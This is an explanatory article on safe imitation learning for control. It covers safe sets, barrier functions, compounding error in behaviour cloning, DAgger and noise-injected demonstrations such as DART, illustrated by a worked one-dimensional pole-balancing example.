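# Safe imitation learning for control: keeping controllers learned from demonstrations within safe sets

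## What does it mean for a learned controller to stay in a safe set?

Imitation learning builds a controller from examples. An expert (a person or a control algorithm) carries out a task, and a learning algorithm fits a function, usually a neural network, to reproduce the expert's actions. Researchers have trained drones, robot arms and self-driving cars this way. The learned controller makes errors, however, and some of them cause collisions. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAFE-GIL* that this can happen even when every demonstration was safe. Safe imitation learning addresses this problem, and most of its methods use a notion of safety from control theory that is stricter than the everyday one.

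### The controller and its copy

The *state* of a system, written $x$, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a car these might be position, heading and speed. The *action* $u$ is whatever the controller can command, such as steering and braking, within physical limits. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state,

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

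where $k$ counts time steps. In continuous time the rule gives a rate of change instead, $\dot{x} = f(x,u)$, and most of the theory exists in both forms. A *controller*, or policy, is a function $\pi$ that picks an action for each state.

A *demonstration* is a record of the states that the expert passed through and the actions the expert took there. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats such records as an ordinary regression problem. Given $N$ pairs of a state $x_i$ and an expert action $\bar{u}_i$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the network to make the average squared error small:

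$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - \bar{u}_i \rVert^2 .$$

Cao and Borrelli (2026) write the loss in this form in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the steps: collect the data, choose a network large enough to capture the expert's behaviour but not so large that it overfits, choose a loss, and minimise it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that for some controllers, which output a probability distribution over actions, training maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. The learned controller's input can also differ from the expert's. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, train controllers that receive only camera images, while the expert knows the true state.

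The expert is often software, commonly model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan with a model of the system and applies the plan's first action. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), engineers run MPC offline to produce training pairs because the network that copies it is often much faster and takes the same time at every step.

The loss $J$ has no term for obstacles, and an error of a given size adds the same amount to $J$ wherever it occurs.

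### Breaking no rule, and being able to go on breaking none

The *constraint set* contains all states that currently violate no rule, such as all positions outside obstacles. All other states form the *failure set*. Ciftci and colleagues give two examples of failure sets, the obstacles around a wheeled robot and the positions off the runway for a taxiing aircraft.

A system can be outside the failure set now and still be unable to avoid entering it later. Suppose a car heads straight for a wall at 1.5 metres per second, has no room to swerve, and can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second. It needs 1.125 metres to stop. One metre from the wall, the car has not hit anything, so it is still outside the failure set, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

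Control theorists therefore look for sets in which a system can remain. A set is *control invariant* if from every state in it some allowed action leads to a next state that also lies in it. The argument then repeats at the next state, and so on for ever. Cao and Borrelli write $\mathcal{K}$ for the largest such set inside the constraint set $\mathcal{X}$, with $\mathcal{U}$ for the allowed actions:

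$$\mathcal{K} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid \text{some } u \in \mathcal{U} \text{ gives } f(x,u) \in \mathcal{K}\}.$$

The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set contains exactly the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure indefinitely. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safe set* as any control invariant set inside the constraint set, whether or not it is the largest. Some authors use "safe set" to mean the constraint set itself. Wang and colleagues computed the largest safe set for a model car on a small race track, with its acceleration limited to 1 metre per second squared. The set shrinks away from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to slow down or turn away.

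Control invariance means only that some action would keep the system in the set, not that a particular controller will pick it. A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if the system, once in the set, never leaves it while that controller acts. A learned controller is safe only if there is a safe set that is forward invariant under it.

A system with a single number for its state is small enough to work through by hand. Let

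$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1, \qquad -0.15 \le u \le 0.15 .$$

One can think of $x$ as the tilt of a pole that a weak motor has to balance. Without the motor, the tilt grows by a fifth at every step, and the pole counts as fallen when $|x|$ exceeds 1.

To hold the state where it is, the controller must apply $u = -0.2x$, and the motor can deliver that only if $|x|$ is at most 0.75. At the edge, full correction gives $1.2(0.75) - 0.15 = 0.75$, so the states with $|x| \le 0.75$ form a control invariant set. It is the largest one. If the state is $0.75 + e$ with $e > 0$, full correction brings it to $0.75 + 1.2e$ and any weaker correction leaves it further out, so the excess grows by at least a fifth per step. From $x = 0.8$, full correction gives 0.81, then 0.822, then 0.836. The state reaches 0.965 after eight steps and 1.008 after nine, so the system obeys every constraint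 for eight steps even though its failure is certain from the start.

The room for error depends on the state. When $|x|$ is at most 0.5, every allowed action keeps the next state within 0.75. At $x = 0.7$, only actions between $-0.15$ and $-0.09$ do, and at $x = 0.75$, only $-0.15$ does. An error of 0.01 in the action therefore does no harm at $x = 0.3$ but can lead to failure at $x = 0.75$. If the copy outputs $-0.14$ there, the squared error is 0.0001, which barely changes $J$, but the next state is 0.76, and full correction from then on only delays the failure until the eighteenth step.

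Cosner and colleagues object to measuring safety by how closely a learned controller follows its expert, because a small deviation from a safe controller may take the system out of the safe set. Safe actions at the recorded states are not enough either. Cao and Borrelli note that lasting safety requires a start inside $\mathcal{K}$, a safe action at every state the system actually visits, and a correct model of the dynamics.

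### Three ways to represent a safe set

In the scalar example, two numbers describe the safe set. For a car or a drone, the safe set is a region in five or more dimensions that rarely has a simple formula, so engineers need another way to tell whether a state or action is acceptable.

A *control barrier function* $h$ is a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. It must also satisfy an inequality at every state in the set, which in continuous time reads

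$$\sup_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the best rate of change of $h$ that any allowed action can achieve, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A controller that satisfies the bound may let $h$ fall quickly deep inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the condition on the edge to work by Nagumo in the 1940s; the modern version extends it to the whole set. They give the theorem that if the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the edge, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality makes the set forward invariant. A near-converse also holds. If some controller can keep a closed and bounded set of this kind invariant, then $h$ is a control barrier function for it.

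In discrete time the condition becomes $h(x_{k+1}) \ge \beta(h(x_k))$, where $\beta$ is again increasing and zero at zero. In the scalar example, with $h(x) = 0.75 - |x|$ and $\beta(s) = s/2$, the state may cover at most half of its remaining distance to the edge in one step. At $x = 0.7$ that distance is 0.05, so the next state may not exceed 0.725 and the action must be $-0.115$ or lower. Invariance alone would allow any action up to $-0.09$. The barrier condition is stricter, so the controller starts to correct earlier.

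Checking an action against a barrier function requires a model of the dynamics but very little computation. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, as it does for many vehicles in continuous time, a computer can find the nearest acceptable action in real time by solving a small quadratic programme. In discrete time the problem is generally harder. The main difficulty is finding $h$. Wang and colleagues stress that no universal method exists and that several of the standard ones assume actuators with no limits. On their race track, one such method produced a "safe" set containing many states from which the car could not be saved. The scalar example shows why, since with no limit on $u$, every state up to $|x| = 1$ would count as safe.

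The *reachability value function* $V$ gives, for each state, the closest the system will come to failure under the best control. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the failure set, negative inside it. In discrete time $V$ satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\{\, l(x),\ \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V(f(x,u)) \,\}.$$

The system comes closest to failure either now or later, and the best action keeps any later approach as distant as possible. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. When a disturbance such as wind acts on the system, Ciftci and colleagues define $V$ by the best control against the worst disturbance. In the scalar example, a disturbance of up to 0.05 per step moves the boundary of the safe set in from 0.75 to 0.5, since $1.2(0.5) - 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5$.

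One computes $V$ by starting from $l$ and applying the equation repeatedly until the values converge. Stopping too early can make an unsafe state look safe. With $l(x) = 1 - |x|$, for example, the state 0.8 has the value 0.035 after eight rounds and $-0.008$ after nine. The classical method also needs an explicit model and a grid over all states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ciftci and colleagues solved a three-dimensional robot problem, with 101 grid points along each axis, in about 17 seconds. Wang and colleagues needed a grid of about 159 million points for a five-dimensional race car, and they put the practical limit at about six dimensions. Beyond that, researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$. Some of these methods need no equations for the dynamics, only a system or simulator to query.

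MPC offers a third representation, which leaves the safe set implicit. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step for a sequence of $H$ actions that respects the constraints, applies the first action, and solves the problem again from the new state. On its own, this enforces the constraints only over the next $H$ steps. In the scalar example, an eight-step plan from $x = 0.8$ satisfies every constraint, but a later violation is unavoidable.

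The remedy is to accept only plans that end in a small set already known to be safe. For many vehicles, this set is standing still. In the scalar example it could be $|x| \le 0.3$, where $u = -0.2x$ holds the state still. A five-step plan can reach this set from anywhere up to about 0.57, and a thirteen-step plan from about 0.71, so a longer horizon brings the certified region closer to the true limit of 0.75. If a valid plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, because the controller can follow the rest of the old plan and add one holding action at the end. A state counts as safe if the optimisation has a solution, which Wang and colleagues call an implicit certificate. This method needs a model that stays accurate over the whole plan, a known safe set for the plan to end in, and an optimisation at every time step. Robust versions of MPC also tighten the constraints within the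 plan to leave a margin for disturbances.

### How strict is the requirement?

Everything so far concerns a *hard* constraint, one that must hold at every step. Much of the literature on learned controllers uses weaker constraints of two kinds, which are easy to confuse.

One is a limit on *expected violations*. A cost $c$ records each violation, and the average total over an episode must stay below a threshold $d$:

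$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d .$$

This is the usual requirement in constrained Markov decision processes, the standard setting for safe reinforcement learning. The other requires the *probability of violation*, the chance that an episode contains any violation, to be at most $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the two are not equivalent.

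Limiting the expected number of violations is different from limiting the probability of failure. Suppose one controller fails in 1% of episodes and spends fifty steps in the failure set each time, while another clips an obstacle for a single step in half of its episodes. Both average half a violation per episode, so a limit on expected violations would accept or reject both. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 therefore guarantees a failure probability below 5%, but it would also exclude the first controller, which fails only 1% of the time.

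It also matters whether a probability applies to each step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level of safety per step. If a controller satisfies its constraint with 99% probability at each step, independently of the other steps, it will violate the constraint at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes.

The right requirement depends on how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with car collisions or voltage limits in a power grid, but warns that they require accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Softer requirements suit training in simulation, or violations the system can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

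### Where a method can act

Ciftci and colleagues divide the remedies into those used while designing the learned controller and those used once it is running. During design, engineers can change the data, for instance by disturbing the expert so that the demonstrations include recoveries from dangerous states. They can also leave the data unchanged and build the safe set into the training loss or the network itself. At run time, they can add a safety filter, which alters the controller's action only when that action would endanger safety.

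The choice determines what the system needs when it runs. A filter needs a usable representation of the safe set and an estimate of the current state, which Ciftci and colleagues consider hard to provide when a robot works from camera images. Cao and Borrelli observe that the filter's guarantee does not carry over to a network trained with it, so the filter has to stay in place after training. A copy made safer through its data or its training can run without a filter, but then it has to choose a safe action at every state it reaches.

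## Why can a copy of a safe expert leave the safe set?

A controller's actions determine which states it meets next. If a driving controller steers slightly wrong, for example, its next view of the road changes. Ordinary supervised learning has no such feedback, so an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. Behaviour cloning trains the copy on states that the expert visited, but the copy then acts in states that its own actions produce. The difference between these two sets of states is called *covariate shift*.

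*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a driving game in which a person steers around a track and linear regression learns to predict the steering angle from the screen. The predictions are about as accurate on held-out recordings as on the training data, so the regression has not overfitted, but the controller still drives off the road. A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the lane, where the screen looks unlike most of the training images, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. More recordings of good driving do not help, because good drivers seldom come near the edge.

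### A crash with zero training error

The same failure occurs in the scalar example, $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, with the safe set $|x| \le 0.75$ inside the constraint set $|x| \le 1$. The expert applies $u = -0.7x$, clipped to the motor's limits of $\pm 0.15$. Near the centre, this halves the tilt at every step. When $|x|$ exceeds about 0.21, the motor is at its limit, but full correction still moves the state inwards if $|x| < 0.75$ and holds it in place if $|x| = 0.75$. The safe set is therefore forward invariant under the expert.

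Suppose every demonstration starts within 0.1 of the centre. The expert never leaves that range, so the data cover only $|x| \le 0.1$. The copy matches the expert exactly on this range. Outside it, the copy holds its value at the nearest edge, which is $u = -0.07$ on the positive side and $u = 0.07$ on the negative side. Its error is zero on the training data and on any new demonstrations that start within 0.1 of the centre.

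Now a gust of wind tilts the pole to 0.5.

| Step | State under the expert | State under the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.609 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.723 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0.798 |
| 7 | 0.032 | 0.887 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.995 |
| 9 | 0.008 | 1.124 |

The copy leaves the safe set at step 6, after which even the expert could not save the pole, and it leaves the constraint set at step 9. A correction of 0.07 exactly balances the growth of the tilt at $x = 0.35$, so the copy recovers only from smaller tilts, whereas the expert recovers from any tilt below 0.75.

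This copy fails only if an outside disturbance acts on the system, because it matches the expert exactly in the region where it normally operates. Most copies also make errors on the expert's own path, and those errors can have the same effect as a disturbance.

### How mistakes add up over an episode

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. The argument is easiest to follow when the expert is deterministic and the actions are discrete, such as "steer left" and "steer right", because every action then either matches the expert's or is a mistake.

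Let an episode last $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy makes a mistake at step $t$ in the states the expert visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the copy takes the same actions as the expert and so meets the same states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that mistake, the copy may be in states that the training data never covered. Low training error puts no limit on what happens there, so the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

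$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\, T = J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a supervised learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 unrelated predictions. The bound on the copy's extra cost is 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this bound is tight, so in some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically with $T$.

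The chance of any failure grows more slowly. If the expert is safe, the copy can fail only after a mistake, so it fails in at most a fraction $T\epsilon$ of episodes, or 10% here. The square comes from the steps after the mistake, when nothing brings the copy back. Both calculations assume that the copy usually reproduces the expert's action exactly.

### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that let the copy influence which states the expert labels. One trains a separate controller for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. The other, SMILe, produces a random mixture of controllers, some of them worse than others. Ross and colleagues replaced both with *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, which works as follows:

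1. Record demonstrations by the expert and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the current copy and record the states it visits. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, chosen at random, so that a poor copy does not waste the whole run.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole set.
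5. Repeat for $N$ rounds and keep the copy that does best on validation data.

In the scalar example, one round is enough to correct the copy at positive tilts. The run from 0.5 passes through tilts between 0.5 and 1, and the expert labels each of them with $-0.15$. If the new copy interpolates linearly between its data points, it applies $u = -0.05 - 0.2x$ between 0.1 and 0.5. This reduces the tilt by 0.05 per step, so the tilt returns from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps. Above 0.5 the copy applies full correction, as the expert does, but the pole had to fall once to produce the data.

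To derive DAgger's bound, imagine that the copy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert the rest, and move the handover later by one step at a time. Each move replaces one expert action with one action of the copy, in a state that the copy itself reached. Let $u_{\max}$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. Adding up the $T$ moves gives an extra cost of at most $u_{\max}T\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the mistake rate in the copy's own states. DAgger finds a controller for which

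$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u_{\max}T\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $u_{\max}T$. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single controller on the states collected over all rounds, and the term $O(1)$ does not grow with $T$.

The result requires an expert who can label any state the copy reaches, and a class of controllers flexible enough to make $\epsilon_N$ small. It also requires a *no-regret* learner, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed controller chosen in hindsight. Strongly convex losses provide this, but the losses used to train neural networks are generally not strongly convex. Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well anyway.

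The size of $u_{\max}$ matters most for safety. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u_{\max}$ is a constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. In the worst case, $u_{\max}$ is of order $T$ and the extra cost again grows quadratically. This happens at the edge of a safe set, where one weak correction leads to a failure that no expert can prevent.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, about 1,000 examples. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the controller did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly alike. SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger's had stopped falling after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped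 well before an obstacle. Copies trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, a position the demonstrations never included. When DAgger's copies reached that position, the expert labelled it with the correct action, and the copies learned to get out.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as still a standard remedy for compounding errors. Its main drawback for a physical system is that a partly trained copy has to act during data collection. Later versions such as SafeDAgger return control to the expert when the copy is likely to make a mistake.

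### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor torque varies continuously, and a learned controller almost never reproduces one exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this undermines the bounds above. They consider functions with slope at most 1 on an interval. From $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can bring its average error down to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it still misses the exact value at practically every new point. If every inexact action counts as a mistake, then $\epsilon = 1$ however much data there is, and the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is useless.

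Rounding the actions to a finite list makes exact matches possible again but leaves a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn only from recordings cannot in general reduce their error below the order of $H$ times the sum of the statistical and rounding errors, where $H$ is the number of steps.

One might still hope that small action errors cause only small deviations when the system is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability. If two runs start at $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive different actions, then

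$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}' \rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1 - x_1'\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\lVert u_k - u_k'\rVert, \qquad \rho < 1,$$

so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They construct a family of problems in which the system has this property both on its own and under the expert. The expert is deterministic and smooth. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations, does not know the dynamics and cannot experiment.

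For this family, some learning algorithm brings the action error on the expert's states down to the order of a small number $\epsilon_n$. But for every algorithm that returns a "simple" controller, there is a problem in the family on which the expected extra cost of running the controller is at least

$$c \cdot \min\{\,1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\,\}.$$

A simple controller uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. $L$ limits how fast the average action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how fast that rate changes. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The theorem does not restrict how the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning and methods that infer the expert's goals, as long as they do not interact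 with the system.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two state directions, and the expert's data near the centre show only one of them. With one choice of the proof's constants, each step under the copy's control multiplies the state in the unseen direction by $1.4 + a$ in one system and by $-0.9 + a$ in the other, where $a$ describes how the copy reacts in that direction. These factors differ by 2.3, so whatever $a$ is, at least one has magnitude 1.15 or more, and deviations in that system grow by at least 15% per step. Doing nothing would stabilise both systems, but it would fail to imitate the expert in the direction the demonstrations show. The small initial error comes from a separate part of the problem, which the copy cannot learn perfectly.

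Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that may be unstable without control. The error can grow like $2^H\epsilon_n$, up to a constant ceiling, for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, even if its controller is random, abrupt or dependent on the whole history. The minimum state dimension required for this proof grows with the logarithm of $H$. Neither theorem covers the scalar example, because it has one dimension and known dynamics. Its copy fails only because of how the fitted function continues beyond the data.

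### What escapes the exponential bound

The theorem for stable systems applies only to simple controllers. A controller can fall outside it by using the history. For example, from a single observed step, it can work out how an unknown one-dimensional system responds and then cancel the growth. A controller can also let its random noise depend on the state, as diffusion policies can. These are networks that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. A third option is to change the action abruptly from one state to the next. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such controllers avoid failure in the paper's particular construction, which is weaker than proving that they are safe in general.

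*Action chunking* is a common practical method that uses the history. The controller predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth when the system is stable on its own. Long chunks would not help in the scalar example, where any deviation grows by a factor of 2.49 during five steps without feedback.

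The benefit of action chunking appears to come from predicting actions from past states. A popular alternative explanation is that the controller makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to err. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) disputes this by comparing chunking with controllers that make a fresh decision at every step but base it on an older state. In theory these controllers reduce compounding error as much as chunking does, and in experiments they perform comparably.

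Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several methods on a stable system built to be hard to imitate. With more training, behaviour cloning's error on held-out expert data fell, but it controlled the system worse. Diffusion policies did better, and chunking improved them further, but random actions beat every learned controller. The system damps random disturbances, while the cloned controller feeds its errors back so that they grow.

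Two other ways to avoid exponential error growth do not depend on the form of the controller. If the dynamics are known, the learner can consider only controllers that stabilise the system, although the search may require a lot of computation. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that even plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Adding noise to the expert's actions during recording is one way to get this spread.

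### Why a small average error is not enough

*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) bounds the distance between the copy's trajectory and the expert's using the copy's action error on the expert's path and an amplification factor,

$$\frac{L_a}{\beta}\left(e^{\beta t} - 1\right),$$

whose constants depend on how the system responds. Such a bound takes account of how large the errors are, but not of their direction.

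In the scalar example, one copy of the expert applies $u = -0.1x$ and another applies $u = -1.3x$, both clipped to the motor's limits. The expert applies $-0.7x$ near the centre, so both copies differ from it by exactly $0.6|x|$ at every recorded state and have the same training loss. The first copy multiplies the tilt by 1.1 at each step. Starting from a tilt of 0.01, it leaves the safe set at step 46, although its mean squared error over an expert demonstration of that length is about one millionth. The second copy multiplies the tilt by $-0.1$, settles faster than the expert and stays in the safe set from every starting point inside it.

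In more than one dimension, an action error's effect on safety depends on its direction, and a control barrier function $h$ measures this effect. If $B$ describes how the action moves the next state, a small action error $e$ changes the next value of $h$ by about $\nabla h \cdot Be$. The error moves the system towards the edge of the safe set if this product is negative, moves it inwards if the product is positive, and has almost no effect on safety at that step if the product is zero.

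The room for outward error also shrinks towards the edge of the safe set. In the scalar example, this room is $0.9 - 1.2|x|$ wherever the expert applies full correction, and it falls to zero at $|x| = 0.75$.

The average also gives little weight to states the expert rarely visits. Suppose one recorded state in ten thousand has a tilt above 0.4, and a copy errs outwards by 0.1 at those tilts but matches the expert exactly at all others. Its mean squared error is one millionth, yet it never recovers from a tilt above 0.4. A copy that errs outwards by 0.01 everywhere has a mean squared error a hundred times larger, but it keeps the pole up from any tilt up to 0.7.

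## What is gained by disturbing the expert during demonstrations?

Disturbing the expert during recording can give the demonstrations the spread that, in the analysis by Simchowitz and colleagues, prevents exponential error growth. At each step the expert chooses an action for the current state, the system receives that action plus a disturbance $d_k$, and the data set receives the state and the action that the expert chose:

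$$u_k = \pi^*(x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\, u_k + d_k), \qquad \text{store } (x_k, u_k).$$

The disturbance takes the system into states that the expert would normally avoid, and the expert's next actions show how to get back. Training then uses the stored state-action pairs, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.

If the copy outputs $\pi^*(x) + e$, the system moves exactly as it would if the expert were in control and a disturbance $e$ were added to its action. Demonstrations with suitable disturbances therefore cover the states that the copy's own errors would lead to.

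In the scalar example, the expert halves the tilt at every step near the centre. Suppose a constant push $d$ away from the centre acts on the pole during recording. The next tilt is $0.5x + d$, so the tilt settles at $2d$. A push of 0.05 takes it to 0.1, which the undisturbed demonstrations already covered. A push of 0.1 takes it to 0.2, where the expert applies $-0.14$. If the copy again holds its last value outside the data, its correction of 0.14 balances the tilt's growth at 0.7 instead of 0.35. After the gust tilts the pole to 0.5, this copy reduces the tilt to about 0.10 in six steps, whereas the copy trained without a push let the pole fall.

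The wider data also allow larger copying errors. A copy whose error is at most 0.1 wherever $|x| \le 0.2$ never leaves that range, since $0.5(0.2) + 0.1 = 0.2$. Staying within $|x| \le 0.1$, where the undisturbed demonstrations lie, would require an error of at most 0.05.

### Which actions and runs to record

The stored action has to leave out the disturbance. At a tilt of 0.2 the expert applies $-0.14$, but with the push the pole receives only $-0.04$. A copy trained on $-0.04$ would hold the tilt at 0.2 forever, because it would have learned the push along with the correction. A random disturbance that averages to zero does not bias the labels this way, but it still makes them noisy. Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of label on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Noise during recording improved the copy when they stored the expert's intended actions and ruined it when they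 stored the noisy ones.

They also recommend leaving some of the runs undisturbed. When the dynamics are nonlinear, even noise that averages to zero can shift the average path, so the disturbed runs may contain too little information about the path the expert would normally take. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in some problems, a learner with only disturbed runs is very likely to keep an error of order $\sigma^4$ even if it fits its data perfectly, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With an equal mixture of clean and disturbed runs, they obtain the bound

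$$J_{\text{traj}} \le C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\, J_{\text{demo}} .$$

$J_{\text{traj}}$ adds up the squared differences between the copy's run and the expert's, with each step capped at 1. $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the copy's squared action error on the mixed demonstrations, and $C$ does not depend on the episode length $T$. The error therefore grows at most linearly with $T$, even if the system is unstable without control. More noise tightens the bound, up to a limit that depends on how sharply the dynamics and the expert's actions curve. The proof requires the dynamics, the expert and the copy to be smooth, and the expert to steer the system back after any disturbance. An expert with a clipped action, like the one in the scalar example, is not smooth where clipping begins.

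The result holds for noise of equal size in all directions of the action. This need not be wasteful, even in a system with many states, because the noise and the copying errors both reach the state only through the action. If an error in some direction grows strongly, noise in that direction does too, and the demonstrations show more of the recovery from it. Near the expert's path, the covariance of the resulting deviations is about $\sigma^2 W$, where the matrix $W$ adds up the lasting effects of all earlier disturbances. In the scalar example, $W = 1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$.

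These results concern closeness to the expert's path, and the accompanying experiments measure reward. Neither counts collisions.

### Fitting random noise to the copy's errors

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise by measuring how the copy errs. Their method, whose name stands for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories, has five steps:

1. Record some demonstrations, with little or no noise, and train a first copy.
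2. Compare the copy's actions with the expert's, preferably on demonstrations kept out of the training data, and compute the covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the differences.
3. Rescale this covariance to match a guess $\alpha$ of the final copy's total squared error over an episode.
4. Record more demonstrations while adding Gaussian noise with the rescaled covariance to the expert's actions.
5. Train a new copy on all the data, and repeat if necessary.

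With $\pi_\theta$ for the current copy and $\operatorname{tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the covariance and its rescaled version are

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\pi_\theta(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\pi_\theta(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\!\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T \operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}\,\hat\Sigma .$$

The measured errors determine the direction of the noise, and $\alpha$ determines its overall size. In an article also titled *DART*, Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) describe a bed-making robot for which the fitted noise was larger along the horizontal direction of the bed. The edge of the sheet varied more in that direction, so the copy made larger errors there when choosing where to grasp.

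The theoretical argument compares the distribution $p$ of the copy's trajectories with the distribution $q$ of the disturbed expert's. If the error at each step is at most 1, the copy's expected total error on its own trajectories differs from that on the training trajectories by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p, q)},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how poorly $q$ accounts for samples from $p$. Without noise, a deterministic expert never produces the actions of an inexact copy, so the divergence is infinite. Gaussian noise makes it finite. That is a weak guarantee, because the two totals can never differ by more than $T$, and the bound is below $T$ only if the divergence is below 2.

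Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained neural network as the expert. Controllers trained with DART performed as well as those trained with DAgger on all four. On the most complex robot, a humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward during recording by only 5%, while the partly trained controllers that DAgger has to run received over 80% less reward than the expert. Equal noise in all directions, with a fixed variance of 1, did badly. In a further test, noise with a randomly chosen covariance sometimes worked as well as DART's when its total size was right, but much worse at other sizes. Zhang and colleagues later found that plain noise of a suitable size matched both DART and DAgger on robots of this kind. The size of the noise therefore seems to matter more than its exact shape, and DART provides a way to estimate that size.

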